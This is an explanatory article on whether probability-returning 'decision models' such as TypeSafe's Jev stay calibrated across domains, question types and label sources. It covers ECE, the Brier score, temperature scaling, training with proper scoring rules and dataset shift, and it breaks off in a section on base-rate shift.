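# Whether a non-generative decision model can stay calibrated across domains and output types

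## What a decision model returns and what calibration means

A decision model is a machine-learning model that answers questions with probabilities instead of generated text. A program sends it a text or a record, called the state, along with one or more questions and the full list of allowed answers for each. The model returns a probability for every allowed answer. TypeSafe AI, a San Francisco company, introduced this interface in September 2026 with a model named Jev. The company calls it a "System One model", after the fast, intuitive mode of thought in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, preferred the plainer term "decision model". Other developers soon adopted the interface. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev and two open-weight families, Laya and Kev, and *SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues,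 2026) compared 21 models, including a decision service from OpenAI.

A decision model appeals to programmers because they can use its probabilities directly in a condition. *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026) describes Jev as a smart `if` statement and sketches a program that sends out a rate card when the probability of a sponsorship inquiry exceeds 0.9 and the product is a developer tool. Otherwise, the program leaves the message for a person. This rule depends on the probabilities being accurate. If only seven in ten messages above the 0.9 threshold are sponsorship inquiries, the program writes to many of the wrong people, and there is no written rationale where someone might notice the mistake. TypeSafe's founder promises in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) that the probabilities are calibrated, which means roughly that answers given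 a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

### One ticket, three kinds of question

In one example, a customer writes in a support ticket that he has been trying for three days to connect his account on Stripe, a payment service, but the connection keeps failing. He says he is losing sales and needs help as soon as possible. *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide, reproduces the response that TypeSafe's quickstart gives for this ticket.

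| Question | Type | Allowed answers | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle it? | choice | technical, billing, sales | technical 0.840, billing 0.159, sales 0.001; confidence 0.596 |
| How frustrated is the customer? | score | 0 calm, 1 frustrated but polite, 2 furious | 1.035; confidence 0.842 |
| Does the message convey urgency? | noul | yes, no | 0.999 |

A noul is a yes-or-no question. The name is short for Bernoulli, the probability distribution with two outcomes. The answer is a single number, the probability of yes, so an answer of 0.999 means the probability of no is 0.001.

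A choice question takes up to 255 named options, and the probabilities over them sum to 1 even when none of the options fits. For this reason, Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) advises developers to add an "other" option.

A score question takes between two and ten ordered levels. The main result is the expected level, Σ k·pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of level k. Very different distributions can give the same expected level. On its own, the 1.035 above could come from a distribution with nearly all the probability on level 1, or from one with about 0.48 on "calm" and 0.52 on "furious". The probabilities for the individual levels distinguish the two. So does the confidence value in the table, which rises as the probability concentrates on one level. The value of 0.842 fits the first distribution, while an almost even split would give a much lower number. In a real case that Jevals recorded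 on 21 September 2026, a ticket about failed payouts was scored on four levels from "Calm" (0) to "Angry" (3). Jev assigned 0.66 to "Frustrated" (level 2) and returned an expected level of 2.34, so practically all of the remaining 0.34 must have been on "Angry". The expected level also treats the steps between levels as equal. Li and colleagues note that an ordering does not establish equal distances, and they take the most probable level as the model's answer.

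For all three types, the model takes a state s and a question q with K allowed answers and computes a list of K non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The types differ only in whether the answers are two opposites, unordered names, or steps on a scale.

### The top-label probability and the "confidence" value

TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the opening page of its documentation, lists a number named confidence beside the probabilities for choice and score answers, but lists nothing comparable for a noul. Confidence differs from the top-label probability, which is the probability of the answer the model ranks first, though the two are easy to confuse. In the Stripe example, the top-label probability is 0.840 and the confidence is 0.596.

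@IT's *「判断に文章は不要」 Jevという確率を返すモデルへの回帰*, an article in the Japanese technology press, describes confidence as a measure from 0 to 1 of how lopsided the distribution is. The numbers for this ticket are consistent with that description. One standard measure of concentration, (K·Σpₖ² − 1)/(K − 1), is 0 when all K options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability; here it gives 0.596. Another, 1 − H/ln K, where H is the entropy, gives 0.594. Rounding in the printed probabilities is enough to explain the difference, so this example does not show which formula is used. Under either one, confidence summarises the shape of the distribution and is not the probability of being right.

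The difference matters when someone sets a threshold. Code that acts without review at 0.8 or above would send the Stripe ticket to the technical team if it checked the top-label probability, but would hold it for a person if it checked the confidence. A developer who wants to know how often "technical" will be correct on tickets like this one should use the top-label probability, 0.840. For a noul, the top-label probability is the larger of p and 1 − p. In the payout ticket, Jev gave 0.07 to the statement that the customer wants a refund, so the answer is "no" with a top-label probability of 0.93.

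### Softmax and temperature

Neural networks usually produce such probabilities from raw scores. The network assigns each option a real number zₖ, which may be negative and has no natural unit, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. T is the temperature, and T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a lower one makes them less equal. For the Stripe ticket, T = 2 turns 0.840, 0.159 and 0.001 into 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02, while T = 0.5 turns them into 0.965, 0.035 and nearly 0. Temperature never changes the order of the options, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same.

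A user can make this temperature adjustment without access to the raw scores, even for a closed model behind an API. The logarithms of the returned probabilities differ from the scores only by a constant, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it assigns a probability p, the share that turn out true is p. In symbols, for every value of p,

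P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p

where Y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not, and p̂ is the probability that the model returned. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, illustrates the definition with spam: of the emails given a spam probability of 0.7, about 70% should be spam.

Calibration is defined over groups of cases. ERR Novaator's *Uus meetod viib närvivõrgu enesekindluse tegeliku täpsusega kooskõlla*, an Estonian report on a doctoral thesis by Markus Kängsepp, uses rain forecasts as an example. A single dry hour does not show that an 80% forecast of rain was bad; one has to collect many hours with the same forecast and count the wet ones. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of a hundred answers and 70 of them are right, it is overconfident.

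Calibration differs from accuracy, and a model can have either without the other. Suppose that 30% of a company's tickets ask for a refund, and that a model returns 0.30 for every ticket. The model is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't distinguish one ticket from another. *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers* (2024), a statistics paper on risk models, warns more generally that even calibrated scores may be distributed differently from the actual probabilities. A model that is right 95% of the time but always assigns its answers a probability of 0.80 is accurate but badly calibrated, because it is underconfident.

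Ranking is separate from calibration. A model ranks its errors well if its wrong answers tend to have lower probabilities than its right ones, even if the probabilities themselves are inaccurate. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that Jev's answers at 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time and its answers between 0.6 and 0.7 only 44% of the time. Accuracy was higher at the higher probability, but the answers between 0.6 and 0.7 were right about twenty points less often than their probabilities implied. These results would satisfy Almeida's explanation of "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", because that explanation describes ranking. In Sharma and colleagues' main tests, Jev's stated probabilities were too low throughout, although no other model ranked its own errors better.

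A program that sends the least certain tenth of all tickets to a person only needs to rank the tickets by certainty. A program needs probabilities that match observed frequencies if it acts alone whenever the chance of error is below one in ten, or if it weighs the harm of a missed fraud against the harm of a false alarm.

### The top answer and the whole distribution

With more than two options, calibration can refer to the top-ranked answer alone or to all the probabilities. A model has top-label calibration if, for example, top-ranked answers given a probability of 0.84 are right 84% of the time. Its whole distribution is calibrated if, among all cases with the same list of probabilities, each option is correct at a rate equal to its probability.

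The second condition is much stricter. Suppose a model returns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for options A, B and C in every case, on data where A is true 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. Its probability for the top answer is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities for B and C are the wrong way round. This error would affect a program that uses the runner-up's probability, but not one that uses only the top answer. In another of the requests that Jevals recorded, a coding agent proposed a command that would overwrite a shared branch of code, and Jev had to choose between running the command, asking a person and blocking it. It gave "ask" 0.50 and "block" 0.49. A decision based only on the first number would ignore the almost equal probability of "block".

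Even a noul, which has only one free number, can pass a top-label calibration test when its probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model returns P(yes) = 0.8 for a hundred cases, of which 70 are yes, and P(yes) = 0.2 for another hundred, of which 10 are yes. Every probability of yes is ten points too high. But the model's top answer is right 70% of the time in the first group, where it is yes, and 90% of the time in the second, where it is no, which averages to 80%. Since the top-label probability is 0.8 in both groups, a top-label test finds no error.

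For choice questions, errors can similarly cancel out between options, for example when a model is overconfident about "billing" and underconfident about "technical". A common remedy is to split a question with many options into several yes-or-no calibration problems and treat each separately. MAPIE's *Calibration*, the documentation of a Python library for uncertainty estimates, describes how to do this.

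### Measuring the gap: expected calibration error

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by their stated probability, compares the average stated probability with the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) · |accᵢ − confᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in bin i, N is the total, accᵢ is the share that were right and confᵢ the average stated probability (not Jev's separate confidence value). Take 100 answers at three levels of probability:

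| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| All | 100 | 73 | 0.73 | | ECE = 0.080 |

On average, the stated probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by eight percentage points, and more than half of that comes from the 30 answers in the middle row. The model is overconfident in every bin, but this can't be determined from the ECE alone. Because the ECE uses absolute differences, an equally underconfident model would also score 0.08.

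The result also depends on the choice of bins. A bin from 0.80 to 0.90 may hold overconfident answers at one end and underconfident ones at the other, and these errors can cancel in the average, according to ERR Novaator. Narrower bins reduce that risk, but each holds fewer answers, so chance affects its average more.

### Why a perfect model would not score zero

Suppose the model behind those 100 answers were perfectly calibrated. Of the 20 answers at 0.55, the expected number correct would be 11, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 across samples, so a count of 9 is unremarkable. Every gap enters the ECE as a positive number, so chance deviations in different bins don't cancel out, and a finite sample shows some calibration error even when the model has none.

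The null ECE is the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show with the same stated probabilities. Sharma and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They keep the model's stated probabilities but replace each real outcome with an artificial one, drawn as "right" with the stated probability, so that the artificial model is calibrated by construction. They compute the ECE of the artificial data, repeat the draw 200 times and average the results.

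For the 100 answers in the table, that average, the null ECE, is about 0.049, so the measured 0.08 is 1.6 times as large. According to Sharma and colleagues, the ratio of measured to null ECE averages 1 for a calibrated model and can reach about 1.5 by chance, so a ratio of 1.6 suggests miscalibration but doesn't prove it. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.08 or worse on roughly one sample in ten. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the null ECE falls to about 0.015, and 0.08 would be about five times as large. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its sample size, and comparing ECEs from samples of different sizes can be badly misleading.

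### The Brier score

ECE has a further weakness. The model that returned 0.30 for every ticket would score a perfect zero. The Brier score avoids this by penalising each forecast individually. It is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

where pᵢₖ is the probability of option k in case i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the true option and 0 for the others. If the technical team was the right one for the Stripe ticket, the penalty is 0.05. If it was billing, the penalty is 1.41. For yes-or-no outcomes it is customary to count only one of the two terms, (p − y)².

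The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who knows the true probability gets the best average score by reporting it. If a statement is true with probability 0.7, a forecast r has an expected Brier score of 0.7·(1 − r)² + 0.3·r², which is lowest at r = 0.7.

What the score does not do is isolate calibration. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that it splits into parts:

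Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how much actual outcomes differ between groups of forecasts, and uncertainty depends only on how common each outcome is. For the 100 answers in the table, counting "the answer was right" as the event, calibration error is 0.0092, resolution is 0.0388 and uncertainty is 0.1971, which gives a Brier score of 0.1675. Removing all the calibration error would lower the score only to 0.158. A model that stated 0.73 for every answer would have no calibration error but a worse Brier score, 0.197. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, cautions against taking a lower Brier score as a sign of better calibration without computing the parts separately.

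### The calibration slope and which way the signs run

ECE shows that something is wrong but not in which direction. Two fitted numbers do that, and they run in opposite directions.

One measure is the temperature, T, that would have made the model's probabilities best fit the outcomes on cases with known answers. If T is above 1, the probabilities needed to be closer together, so the model was overconfident; if it is below 1, the model was underconfident. Sharma and colleagues fit T on one half of the cases and test it on the other. They discard the fit when the model got every case in the first half right, because with no errors the best T approaches zero.

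The other is the calibration slope. It comes from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the stated probabilities:

ln[P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)] = a + b · ln[p̂ / (1 − p̂)]

Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. A slope b below 1 means overconfidence, because the stated log-odds have to shrink to match how often the answers are true. With a = 0, answers stated at 0.90 are true 75% of the time if b = 0.5 and almost 99% of the time if b = 2. For a question with two answers and a = 0, the slope is 1/T, which is why overconfidence corresponds to b below 1 but T above 1.

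| | Stated probabilities | Fitted temperature | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | too extreme | above 1 | below 1 |
| Underconfident | not extreme enough | below 1 | above 1 |

A slope near 1 doesn't rule out overconfidence, so the intercept a matters too. If the 100 answers in the worked example came from yes-or-no questions, the best temperature would be about 1.36, a clear sign of overconfidence. But a regression on whether each answer was right, with the intercept left free, gives a slope of 0.98, and the whole error appears in the intercept, which is −0.53.

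### Calibrated on what, for which question, by whose labels

Each of these quantities depends on both the model and the collection of cases used to measure it, so a different collection can give a different result. Molas imagines two companies that define spam in the same way but receive different mail. The same message and question get the same probability at both companies, but that probability may match the frequency at only one. Medical regulators have long worked with this restriction. According to an entry on a calibration toolkit in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, the data must represent the population on which the device is meant to work, and wrong labels or an unaddressed shift in how common the condition is can make the results misleading.

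The question's type, wording and list of options also have to be fixed. A good calibration record on nouls about urgency is no evidence of calibration on a choice among 77 kinds of banking request. Calibration on each question separately also doesn't carry over to a combination of them. Jev evaluates every question in isolation, but a program such as the one Copes sketches acts only when two answers both come out a certain way. How often both are right depends on whether their errors tend to fall on the same messages, which can't be determined from the returned probabilities.

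Calibration also depends on who decides which answers are correct. Sharma and colleagues generate their support tickets with a program and compute the labels from a written rule. In one ticket, a customer asks for a change of email address, can still log in, is angry and has an enterprise contract. The rule gives one point each for the request, the anger and the contract, so the priority is indisputably 3. Li and colleagues mostly keep the labels of existing public datasets, after a review by people and language models. According to Sharma and colleagues, TypeSafe's own evaluation compared Jev with the average of two frontier language models. The answer to a question like "How frustrated is the customer?" is a matter of judgement, so a model could be calibrated against one team of annotators and overconfident against a stricter one.

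The model version also matters, since a hosted model can change without any action by its users. In Copes' example, a request for "jev-latest" returned a response labeled version 1.13.0, while Li and colleagues tested version 1.14.

A complete calibration claim therefore has to specify a model version, a population of cases D, a question q with its options, and a labelling procedure L. The claim is that, among the cases from D where the model gives option k probability c, L gives k as the answer to q in a share c of them. An evaluation can establish this, within sampling error, for one combination of D, q and L at a time. TypeSafe sells Jev for any text and any question that fits the three types, to customers whose data and labels it has never seen, so it is in effect claiming that one fixed model is calibrated for every such combination.

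## How the probabilities are produced and trained

A claim that broad would have to rest on how Jev computes its probabilities and how TypeSafe trained it. TypeSafe has disclosed little about either, although several developers of open decision models have documented both for their own systems.

### From a ticket to a distribution

*Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (Hume, 2026) gives a schematic request. A customer writes that three payouts have failed although the bank says everything is fine. The program requests a decision on which team should handle the ticket (payments, account or other) and whether it needs urgent human attention.

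The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, a long list of numbers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, then updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector, so the vector for "failed" comes to reflect what failed and how often. Developers usually start with a transformer already trained on large amounts of text, because a few thousand labelled tickets would be too few to learn the meaning of a word like "payout" from.

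A language model would use the last vector to predict the next token, append that token to the text and repeat. A decision model instead passes the vectors to a small function called the readout, or head, which maps them to one raw score per option. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Scores of 3.2 for payments, 0.5 for account and −0.2 for other give 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03, the invented probabilities in Hume's example. The yes-or-no question needs only one score, z, and the probability of yes is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a score of −0.32 gives 0.42. Ordinary code writes these numbers into the response.

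This computation does not guarantee that 0.91 is correct. An untrained network with the same head would also return three positive numbers that sum to 1. Rahimi, Alemohammad and colleagues (2026) note in *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* that, for decision models in general, normalisation guarantees a valid distribution, but the distribution can still be systematically overconfident or underconfident.

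### Encoders, adapted decoders and narrow models

Open decision models differ mainly in which tokens can influence which others, and in where the head gets its scores.

Laya, from Convai Innovations, is an encoder with bidirectional attention, so a token's vector can reflect the text after it as well as before it. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026), a study of compact encoders for such decisions, reports that Laya has 421 million parameters and is based on the pretrained encoder ModernBERT. According to *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026), each question gets its own sequence, so ten questions about one ticket require ten passes over the ticket. The sequence contains the instruction, then the options, each behind a special marker token, and then the state, cut to a fixed length. A two-layer head computes a score from the vector at each marker. The developers calibrate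 the output separately for each question type and number of options.

Most open decision models instead adapt a decoder, the type of transformer that generates text in chatbots. Kev is one of them. *Jeva* (2026), which presents a rival model, lists Kev-4B as built on Qwen3.5-4B, a pretrained language model. In a decoder, a token's vector cannot depend on later tokens. One way to get probabilities from a decoder is to label the options with letters and use the probability of each letter as the next token. Another is a pointer head, which compares a vector at the end of the request with the vector at the last token of each option and gives better matches higher scores. Because the head selects a position in the request rather than a word from a fixed vocabulary, it works for three options or seventy. Antunes and colleagues describe a similar readout in the decoders of the open Decision family.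 With either readout, an option's vector can reflect the options before it but not those after it, so the order of the options can affect the answer.

Antunes and colleagues at the Brazilian company Softplan designed their narrow decision model to rule this out. It serves a single organisation, such as a public legal office routing court communications. The request forms a tree, with the state at the root, the questions below it and the options below each question. Each token can draw only on its own block of text and the blocks above it. The state's vectors therefore don't depend on the questions, and no question can influence another. All the options of a question have the same position numbers, so the network treats them as unordered. A small additional network then compares the option vectors before softmax. On one graphics card, encoding a state of 4,096 tokens took 59 milliseconds,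 and each further question about that state added at most 4.9 milliseconds.

This isolation helps with testing calibration. If the other questions in a request can't change an answer, the results of testing a question alone still hold when a program asks it with fifty others. Isolation doesn't help when none of the options fits. For that case, *Jeva* and the narrow model both provide a separate probability of "none of these".

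### What an outsider could infer about Jev

TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture. Hume tried to infer it from about 10,000 API calls, examining, for example, how response time grew with the length of the state and how reordering the questions affected the results. Hume concluded, while calling this speculative, that Jev is a decoder that encodes the state once, processes each question in a separate branch and obtains the probabilities directly from a head. If so, the service would process 2,000 state tokens instead of 100,000 when answering fifty questions about a 2,000-token incident report.

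Some of this agrees with TypeSafe AI's documentation that Jev evaluates questions in parallel and in isolation, and that adding more of them barely changes the response time. Hume also suspects that Jev uses a sparse mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Hume is least certain of this part, which rests largely on the argument that such a design would suit the task.

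Calibration depends on which labels TypeSafe trained on and how it penalised wrong probabilities. Response times can't show either, though they can show which computations a service shares between questions.

### What TypeSafe has said about training

Almeida attributes Jev's performance to a new architecture, a "parallel sampler" and a training method named Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, or RLCD. The launch post claims that Jev matches existing language models on short decisions, with response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of $0.042 per million input tokens. Anyone with access can check the speed and the price, but the post gives only the aim of RLCD. Other developers train language models on human preferences or on answers that a program can verify, while RLCD optimises for "epistemically honest probabilities". Antunes and colleagues note that TypeSafe has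 not published the method, so outsiders don't know what the reward is.

TypeSafe has also published results from a customer, Deel. On one task, the share of answers that matched an approved answer rose from 70% with a frontier language model to 97% with Jev. On another, agreement with human reviewers about expense categories rose from 50% to 86%. Rahimi and colleagues point out that the datasets, sample sizes and models in the comparison are undocumented. Even if the figures are correct, they measure accuracy, not calibration.

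In *What Is RLCD?*, Zhang (2026) guesses that the method extends reward modelling, which trains a network to predict which of two answers people prefer. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, answer A beats answer B with probability exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B)). The Plackett–Luce model extends this to any number of candidates, and its probability for the first choice is the softmax formula. On Zhang's reading, Jev is a reward model whose candidates are the declared options. This would explain the form of the output, but calibration depends on the penalty used in training.

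### Why the true probability minimises the Brier score

Suppose that a share π of all cases with a given state and question are "yes", and that the model states the probability r. For a single case the Brier score is (r − Y)², where Y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Write r − Y as (r − π) + (π − Y), square it and take the average over the cases:

E[(r − Y)²] = (r − π)² + 2(r − π)·E[π − Y] + E[(π − Y)²] = (r − π)² + π(1 − π)

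The middle term disappears because the average of Y is π. The last term, π(1 − π), doesn't depend on r. The average score is therefore lowest at r = π, and any other forecast raises it by (r − π)². With several options, the same steps apply to each one, and the excess Σₖ(rₖ − πₖ)² is zero only if every probability is right.

The log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, has its minimum at the same point but penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Antunes and colleagues train on the sum of the log-loss and the Brier score for nouls and choice questions. For score questions, they replace the Brier score with the ranked probability score, which penalises probability more the further it is from the true level.

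Reinforcement learning can lead to the same minimum. Antunes and colleagues analyse eve-rlcd, Anthony Maio's open imitation of RLCD. The model samples an option a according to its own probabilities and receives the reward cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over the sampling, the parameters move in the direction

Σₐ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ) ∇ln pₐ = Σₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σₐ (pₐ − cₐ)²

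where ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a quantity increases fastest. The right-hand side is half the downhill gradient of the Brier score, so this form of reinforcement learning minimises the Brier score by another route.

The subtracted pₐ is essential for training accurate probabilities. Suppose one of two answers is right 70% of the time and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as is common when developers train language models on verifiable tasks. A model that picks that answer with probability p earns 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p on average. This is highest at p = 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though the accurate probability is 0.7.

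Sampling makes sense when a company learns only whether the team it chose was the right one. If the company knows the right answer, the direct penalty has the same optimum and less random noise. *Bongard* (2026), about another open decision model, mentions further community projects that imitate RLCD with proper scoring rules. TypeSafe may use something similar, but the name alone doesn't establish it.

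### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes r can be chosen freely for each case, but a network has to produce r for every request from one set of parameters, trained on a limited number of labels.

If answers given probability p are right with frequency f, replacing p with f lowers their average Brier score by (p − f)². A model is therefore calibrated on a population if no such replacement would improve its score there. Even a crude model can meet this condition without finding the true probability of every case, provided that training has removed every difference between p and f.

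But the condition applies to the training mix as a whole. Suppose a model gives half of its 0.8 answers to nouls and half to choice questions, and is right 90% of the time on the nouls and 70% on the choice questions. It is right 80% of the time overall, so it is calibrated on the mix but on neither question type, and replacing 0.8 with another single number would not help. Adjusting for question type would lower the Brier score of these answers by 0.01. Since the question is part of the input, a flexible enough network could learn that adjustment. It would have to learn similar ones for every subject and every kind of option list, and each would need enough labelled cases to distinguish a real gap from chance. Small gains in a rare category barely change the total score, so training can end with large errors there.

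The design of the head can also limit what a network learns. Antunes and colleagues refitted the final layer of their model in different ways on the same stored vectors. The log-loss was 1.181 when the layer scored each option separately and 0.799 when it used the output of the small network that compares the options. Both versions minimised a proper scoring rule, but the first could not represent probabilities as good as the second's.

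The same model was overconfident after training on limited data. Its developers trained it only on proper scoring rules, with about 2,700 synthetic communications in the last stage, and then tested it on held-out synthetic text and organisation charts. On choice questions, its average confidence was 0.865 but its accuracy was 0.678, and its ECE was 0.188. The new charts may explain some of this error. Overfitting is another likely cause, because a network that already answers its training cases correctly can keep lowering the log-loss by moving its probabilities closer to 1, even though it will still make mistakes on new cases. A temperature fitted on separate synthetic cases reduced the ECE to 0.033, so most of the calibration error was overconfidence that training had not removed.

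Laya's developers also trained it with strictly proper scoring rules, using a reinforcement-learning scheme that adds random noise to the raw scores. *Joint or Per-Option?* reports that an independent reproduction found Laya underconfident. Proper scoring rules thus did not prevent overconfidence or underconfidence. The proof doesn't rule out such errors, because it covers only the population that supplied the labels. Molas's objection about companies with different data therefore applies even if RLCD works as intended.

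### Larger models as the yardstick

The proof also assumes that Y is what actually happened, but TypeSafe's evaluation used the average of two frontier language models' outputs as its reference. This is practical because a large model can estimate a probability for every ticket without human labelling. The true probability can't be looked up, since the outcome of a single ticket is only ever 0 or 1.

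But the same algebra works for any target. If a larger model's prediction t replaces Y, the average of (r − t)² is lowest when r equals the average t, regardless of what actually happens. Rahimi and colleagues cover both cases with a training loss whose target is a distribution over the options, where an ordinary label is the special case with all the probability on the true answer. When the larger model's predictions are the target, in training or in testing, a model scores best by reproducing them, including their mistakes.

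Suppose the two larger models give each of 1,000 messages "urgent" probabilities of 0.88 and 0.92, which average to a reference of 0.90, but only 700 of the messages are urgent. A decision model that returns 0.90 for all of them matches the reference but is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A model that returns 0.70 is calibrated, but appears to be 20 points off when compared with the reference. If the reference is wrong by e on a group of cases and the decision model stays within d of the reference, the decision model is wrong by at least e − d, so closer agreement raises the minimum error. Averaging two references helps only if their errors have opposite signs, which is doubtful for models trained on much the same text.

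Almeida's own comparison describes language models as "overconfident and inconsistent" when prompted for a confidence estimate. The two reference models may have produced their probabilities in some other way, but those would also need to be checked against outcomes. Without that check, Jev's agreement with them is evidence that it can imitate larger models with fewer resources, which is useful but doesn't show that its probabilities are calibrated.

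Softplan's work on real legal documents has the same limitation, which Antunes and colleagues acknowledge. They trained their model to assign documents to 28 types, using labels from the company's existing language-model classifier. On 9,092 held-out documents, the new model agreed with the old classifier 91.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.011, so its probabilities are well calibrated for predicting the classifier's answers. Suppose the new model assigns a probability of 0.95 to its answers for a group of documents, the classifier agrees on 95% of them, and 90% of those shared answers are correct. The new model is then right on between 85.5% and 90.5% of the group, even though its measured calibration there is perfect.

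### What leaving out text generation contributes

A decision model doesn't generate text, so it doesn't have to express its uncertainty by writing "90%". As Hume explains, a language model's probability of producing those words is not its probability of being right. Developers can apply a proper scoring rule directly to a decision model's output and can inspect every option. The model also can't return an answer outside the list of options. Almeida is right in that sense that Jev "can't hallucinate", but Jev can still give a probability of 0.99 to a wrong answer.

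Ordinary language models can supply such distributions too. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) compares Jev and two open decision models with two general models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B IT. For the general models, it computes the likelihood of each valid answer code and normalises the results, but it cautions that this readout may affect the comparison. Rahimi and colleagues describe AnyJev, an open project that gives existing language models the typed interface without changing the weights of their main network.

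Leaving out text also prevents the model from working through intermediate steps before it answers. TypeSafe AI recommends questions that a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds. On harder questions, a decision model will probably be less accurate, but it could remain calibrated if its probabilities fell along with its accuracy. To learn this, it would need labelled examples of hard questions and a penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A model that also writes text could learn from the same examples.

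## Why calibration on one set of data need not hold on another

Even a decision model trained on real outcomes learns only how often answers are right in its training data. Molas based his September 2026 objection on this. In his example, two companies define spam the same way but receive different mail. The model gives both the same probability for the same message, even if such messages turn out to be spam more often at one company than at the other. It therefore "may be calibrated for one company but not for the other". Molas sees this as a consequence of Jev's main attraction, which is that a customer can use it without collecting any training data. The model has therefore never been fitted to that customer's data.

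Published accounts of the service support his premise. According to PromptQL's *How Does Jev Handle Governance and Human Review?*, the same weights serve every account, and TypeSafe does not fine-tune them on customer data. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* adds that Jev retains no memory between requests, so only the request itself can make a difference. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, lists later decision models from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI, and the objection also applies to any of them that uses the same fixed weights for all customers.

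If messages given the same probability are spam more often at one company than at the other, that probability can be right for at most one of them. Suppose that, of the messages given 0.70, 70% are spam at company A and 50% at company B. Then 0.70 is right only for A. If the two shares differ by d, any single probability is off by at least d/2 for at least one company. But different data don't always produce different shares. The companies may differ in the mix of messages they receive, in how common spam is, or in what they count as spam, and these affect the shares in different ways.

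### A different mix of inputs

Suppose company A receives mostly invoices and company B mostly job applications, but any given message is as likely to be spam at one company as at the other. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The distribution of the inputs s changes, while P(Y = 1 | s), the probability of "yes" for a given input, stays the same.

Write η(s) for that probability. A model that returns exactly η(s) for every message is calibrated at both companies. Every message to which it gives the probability p has a chance p of being spam, so the average over any mix of such messages is also p:

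P(Y = 1 | η(s) = p) = E[η(s) | η(s) = p] = p

A difference in mail is therefore not enough for Molas's conclusion. However, a model can be calibrated on a population without knowing η, because errors can cancel between subjects just as they can between nouls and choice questions in a training mix. Take 1,000 answers with a top-label probability of 0.8, half of them about banking messages and half about software tickets:

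| Domain | Answers at 0.8 | Right | Share right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Software | 500 | 350 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 0 |

The pooled ECE is zero although the model is ten points off in both domains. It is even below the null ECE, the value a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance, which is about 0.010 for 1,000 such answers. The error shows up only when each domain is measured separately. The null ECE for the 500 answers in each domain is about 0.014, and the measured ECE of 0.10 is seven times as large.

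The ECE of zero also depends on the even split. If 80% of the messages were about banking, the same model's answers at 0.8 would be right 86% of the time, and if 10% were, 72% of the time. A company that handles only software tickets and acts on answers at 0.8 without review would be wrong in 30% of those cases instead of the expected 20%. A vendor that tests a model on many subjects together can report a very low ECE that none of its customers will get on their own data.

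This affects every fallible model that answers questions that have definite answers. If one of Sharma and colleagues' rule-labelled tickets contains everything the rule needs, η is 0 or 1 for every possible priority. If a model returns 0.8 for such a ticket, that number reflects the model's own limits rather than η, and how often its answers at 0.8 are right depends on the mix of tickets it receives.

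### A different base rate

Now suppose that half of company A's mail is spam but only 5% of company B's, while spam looks the same at both companies and so does legitimate mail. This is a base-rate shift. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message is spam are

P(Y = 1 | s) / P(Y = 0 | s) = [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)] · [π / (1 − π)]

where π is the base rate, the share of all mail that is spam. The first factor on the right measures how much more often the message occurs among spam than among legitimate mail, which is the same at both companies. Only the second factor changes, so

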